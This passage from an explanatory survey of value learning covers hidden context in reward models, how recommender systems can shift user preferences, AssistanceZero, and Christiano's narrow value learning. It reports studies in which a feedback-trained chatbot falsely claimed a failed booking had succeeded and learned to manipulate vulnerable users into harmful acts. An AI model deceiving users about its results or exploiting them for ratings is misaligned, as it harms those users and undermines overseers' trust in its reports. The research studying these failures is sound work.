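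Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a user's income. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

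The rule can rank an answer first even when most people prefer another. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. People who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

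Averaging everyone's benefit isn't obviously better, because it can let a few people with extreme preferences control the outcome. Comparisons also don't contain enough information to compute that average reliably. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like a similar kind of noise for every option, which is closer to what happens when people with the same goal judge a walking robot.

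Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, as a remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which people had judged some chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the two kinds of judgment were mixed and unlabelled, hidden context accounted for 47% of the variation in value in one version of the model, compared with 11% for the helpfulness data and 23% for the harmlessness data alone.

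They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data rated the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% instead of 68%). The improvement came from the penalty for disagreement, because without it the new model rated the harmful answer higher 32% of the time.

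In this dataset, people disagreed because researchers had given them different instructions. They might have agreed entirely if asked the same question, so the experiment doesn't test a conflict between people with different values. The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, which sorted robot users into groups, came closer to testing one, but its users were scripts, not people. A method that detects disagreement doesn't determine whose preference should win. A cautious average of the Pell Grant ratings, for example, could still leave out the grant.

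### Preferences that the agent can change

A Pong agent's play won't make its judge start to prefer missed balls. But a chatbot or news feed that someone uses every day can change what that person wants, and training may reward it for doing so. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but seeing it changes him so that he would rate the next one +100.

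If showing Bob something else scores 0, three conspiracy theories in a row score $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings at the time he gives them will therefore convert him. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him from conversion. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing them to him permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and consider it a risk of learning a reward model first and optimising it afterwards, at least on one interpretation of that method. For instance, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's wishes during a bad period might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

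Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of good behaviour for people whose preferences change. Some allowed influence that people wouldn't want, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Part of the difficulty is that the same ratings could describe bad influence or good influence, such as when someone hates his first piano lessons and later loves playing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

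Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a related risk by taking a small language model that already had safety training and training it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage the users who would rate it well for doing so.

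The most worrying result came when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and still gave the others appropriate advice, so a test on typical users could easily miss the problem. Adding safety data to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

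All the users were language models, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They created the vulnerable users by asking a language model for descriptions that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, which real users may not reveal so clearly. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that ratings from real users can push a model in a similar direction.

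Every conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot mostly learned to get good ratings from users as they already were. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether it would learn to change a person's tastes over months, as the system in Bob's example does.

### Working out the goal while helping

In most of these experiments, the goal stays fixed and the agent has thousands of attempts to learn it. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to learn what each user wants while helping them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on.

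Their game is set in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house to be built, but the assistant sees only the world and the person's actions in it. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for the assistant to consider one at a time. Its neural network predicts how likely each type of block is at each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan. If the network gives stone a 70% chance at some position, placing stone there earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average. With a 40% chance, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait or work on something else.

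An assistant trained with PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier sections, built at most 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build very little. AssistanceZero, which learns the predictions separately, built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

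Real participants then built the same house alone and with three helpers. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they gave 3.1 to AssistanceZero, 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 4.0 to an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections without any special rule for them. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed other wrong blocks.

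The experiment didn't include an assistant trained on people's comparisons, because the researchers thought single moves would be too hard to judge. It's hard to say, for example, whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. Without that assistant, the experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better than the methods in the earlier sections.

The assistant had to discover a goal that the person already knew, because the blueprint specified every block before the game began. The blueprint also made it possible to score the assistant. During training, the researchers gave the network the right answers for thousands of simulated games, and it practised with a model of human players based on 18 recorded sessions from five people. An assistant for someone who is still deciding what kind of house they want would have no blueprint to train on. As in Bob's example, its early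 suggestions could also affect what the person ends up wanting.

### Situations for which nobody has criteria

Someone who is still choosing a house knows roughly what makes a house good, but in *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah points out that people haven't yet developed criteria for judging situations they have never faced. This is a deeper obstacle than a hidden goal, because the criteria the system is meant to learn may not exist yet. Christiano's examples include unforeseen technologies and population ethics, which covers questions such as whether a world with more people is better.

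*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a related philosophical puzzle. A chess program can learn that its queen is valuable by checking whether keeping the queen helps it win. The queen is valuable only as a means to winning, so the program will give it up to win the game. To learn that winning itself is worthwhile, the program would need a further standard for judging wins, and that standard would then be its real goal. The same argument applies to any goal that a system is supposed to learn as an end in itself.

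One answer, which Petersen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to give the system a fixed goal that it doesn't fully know, such as realising whatever values are written in a sealed envelope. Learning then changes the system's beliefs about the goal but not the goal itself. AssistanceZero works in much this way, with a blueprint in place of the written values. But values may be partly undefined for situations that nobody has thought about.

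InstructGPT comes closest to testing harder value learning, because it handled some kinds of request that were rare in its training data. But the contractors who checked its answers could still decide which answer was better. All the experiments rely on such a judgment, a known answer or a built-in score, and none of these exists where people have no criteria yet.

### Christiano's case for the narrow approach

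Ambitious value learning would have to work without any of the six conditions. Christiano argues in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* that the narrow approach can probably achieve much more than it first appears to, so people may not need the ambitious version.

His main argument concerns instrumental goals. People who have never worked out what ultimately matters to them can still want to keep control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand their situation better. A system could use all its ability to pursue these goals, and its users would still control what it gained and could decide later how to use it. The system could also keep asking them questions as circumstances changed, so it wouldn't have to guess about situations radically different from any in its training.

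Christiano also suggests that a narrow learner could help people work out their own values. Someone thinking through a hard question makes errors that defeat their own immediate purpose, and a system could correct these without answering the question itself. An outcome could then count as valuable if the person would judge it so after long deliberation with this help. Finally, in what he calls bootstrapping, people with good AI assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals could be all they need.

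Christiano had doubts about narrow value learning. A sufficiently capable machine could make long-term plans far better than any person's, and people will eventually want to use such plans. Using them goes well beyond correcting errors people would recognise. Christiano expected effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but admitted that the relationship between the two problems was poorly understood.

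The argument from instrumental goals depends on a concept of "meaningful control" that stays accurate under strong optimisation. The experiments are discouraging on this point, because learned rewards for tasks as simple as scratching an itch failed when an agent optimised them. The argument also assumes that a system can keep asking its users. The experiments give this premise some support, because new comparisons repaired the reward models of the Atari agents. But the people making those comparisons could see what had gone wrong. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that people might also approve of a system that only appears to leave them in control.

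Helping people deliberate requires a way to distinguish their mistakes from their considered judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. An assumption in Christiano's proposal might help, since it limits corrections to errors that people would recognise as errors. None of these experiments tested that assumption by having a system help someone think through a question. Wu and colleagues' book summaries came closest, since the model helped people judge its own work, though its errors could mislead them.

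AssistanceZero offers modest support for bootstrapping, because it saved people work on a goal it had to infer. But the participants already had a finished blueprint, so it helped them carry out a plan. Christiano's argument also depends on AI helping people make plans.
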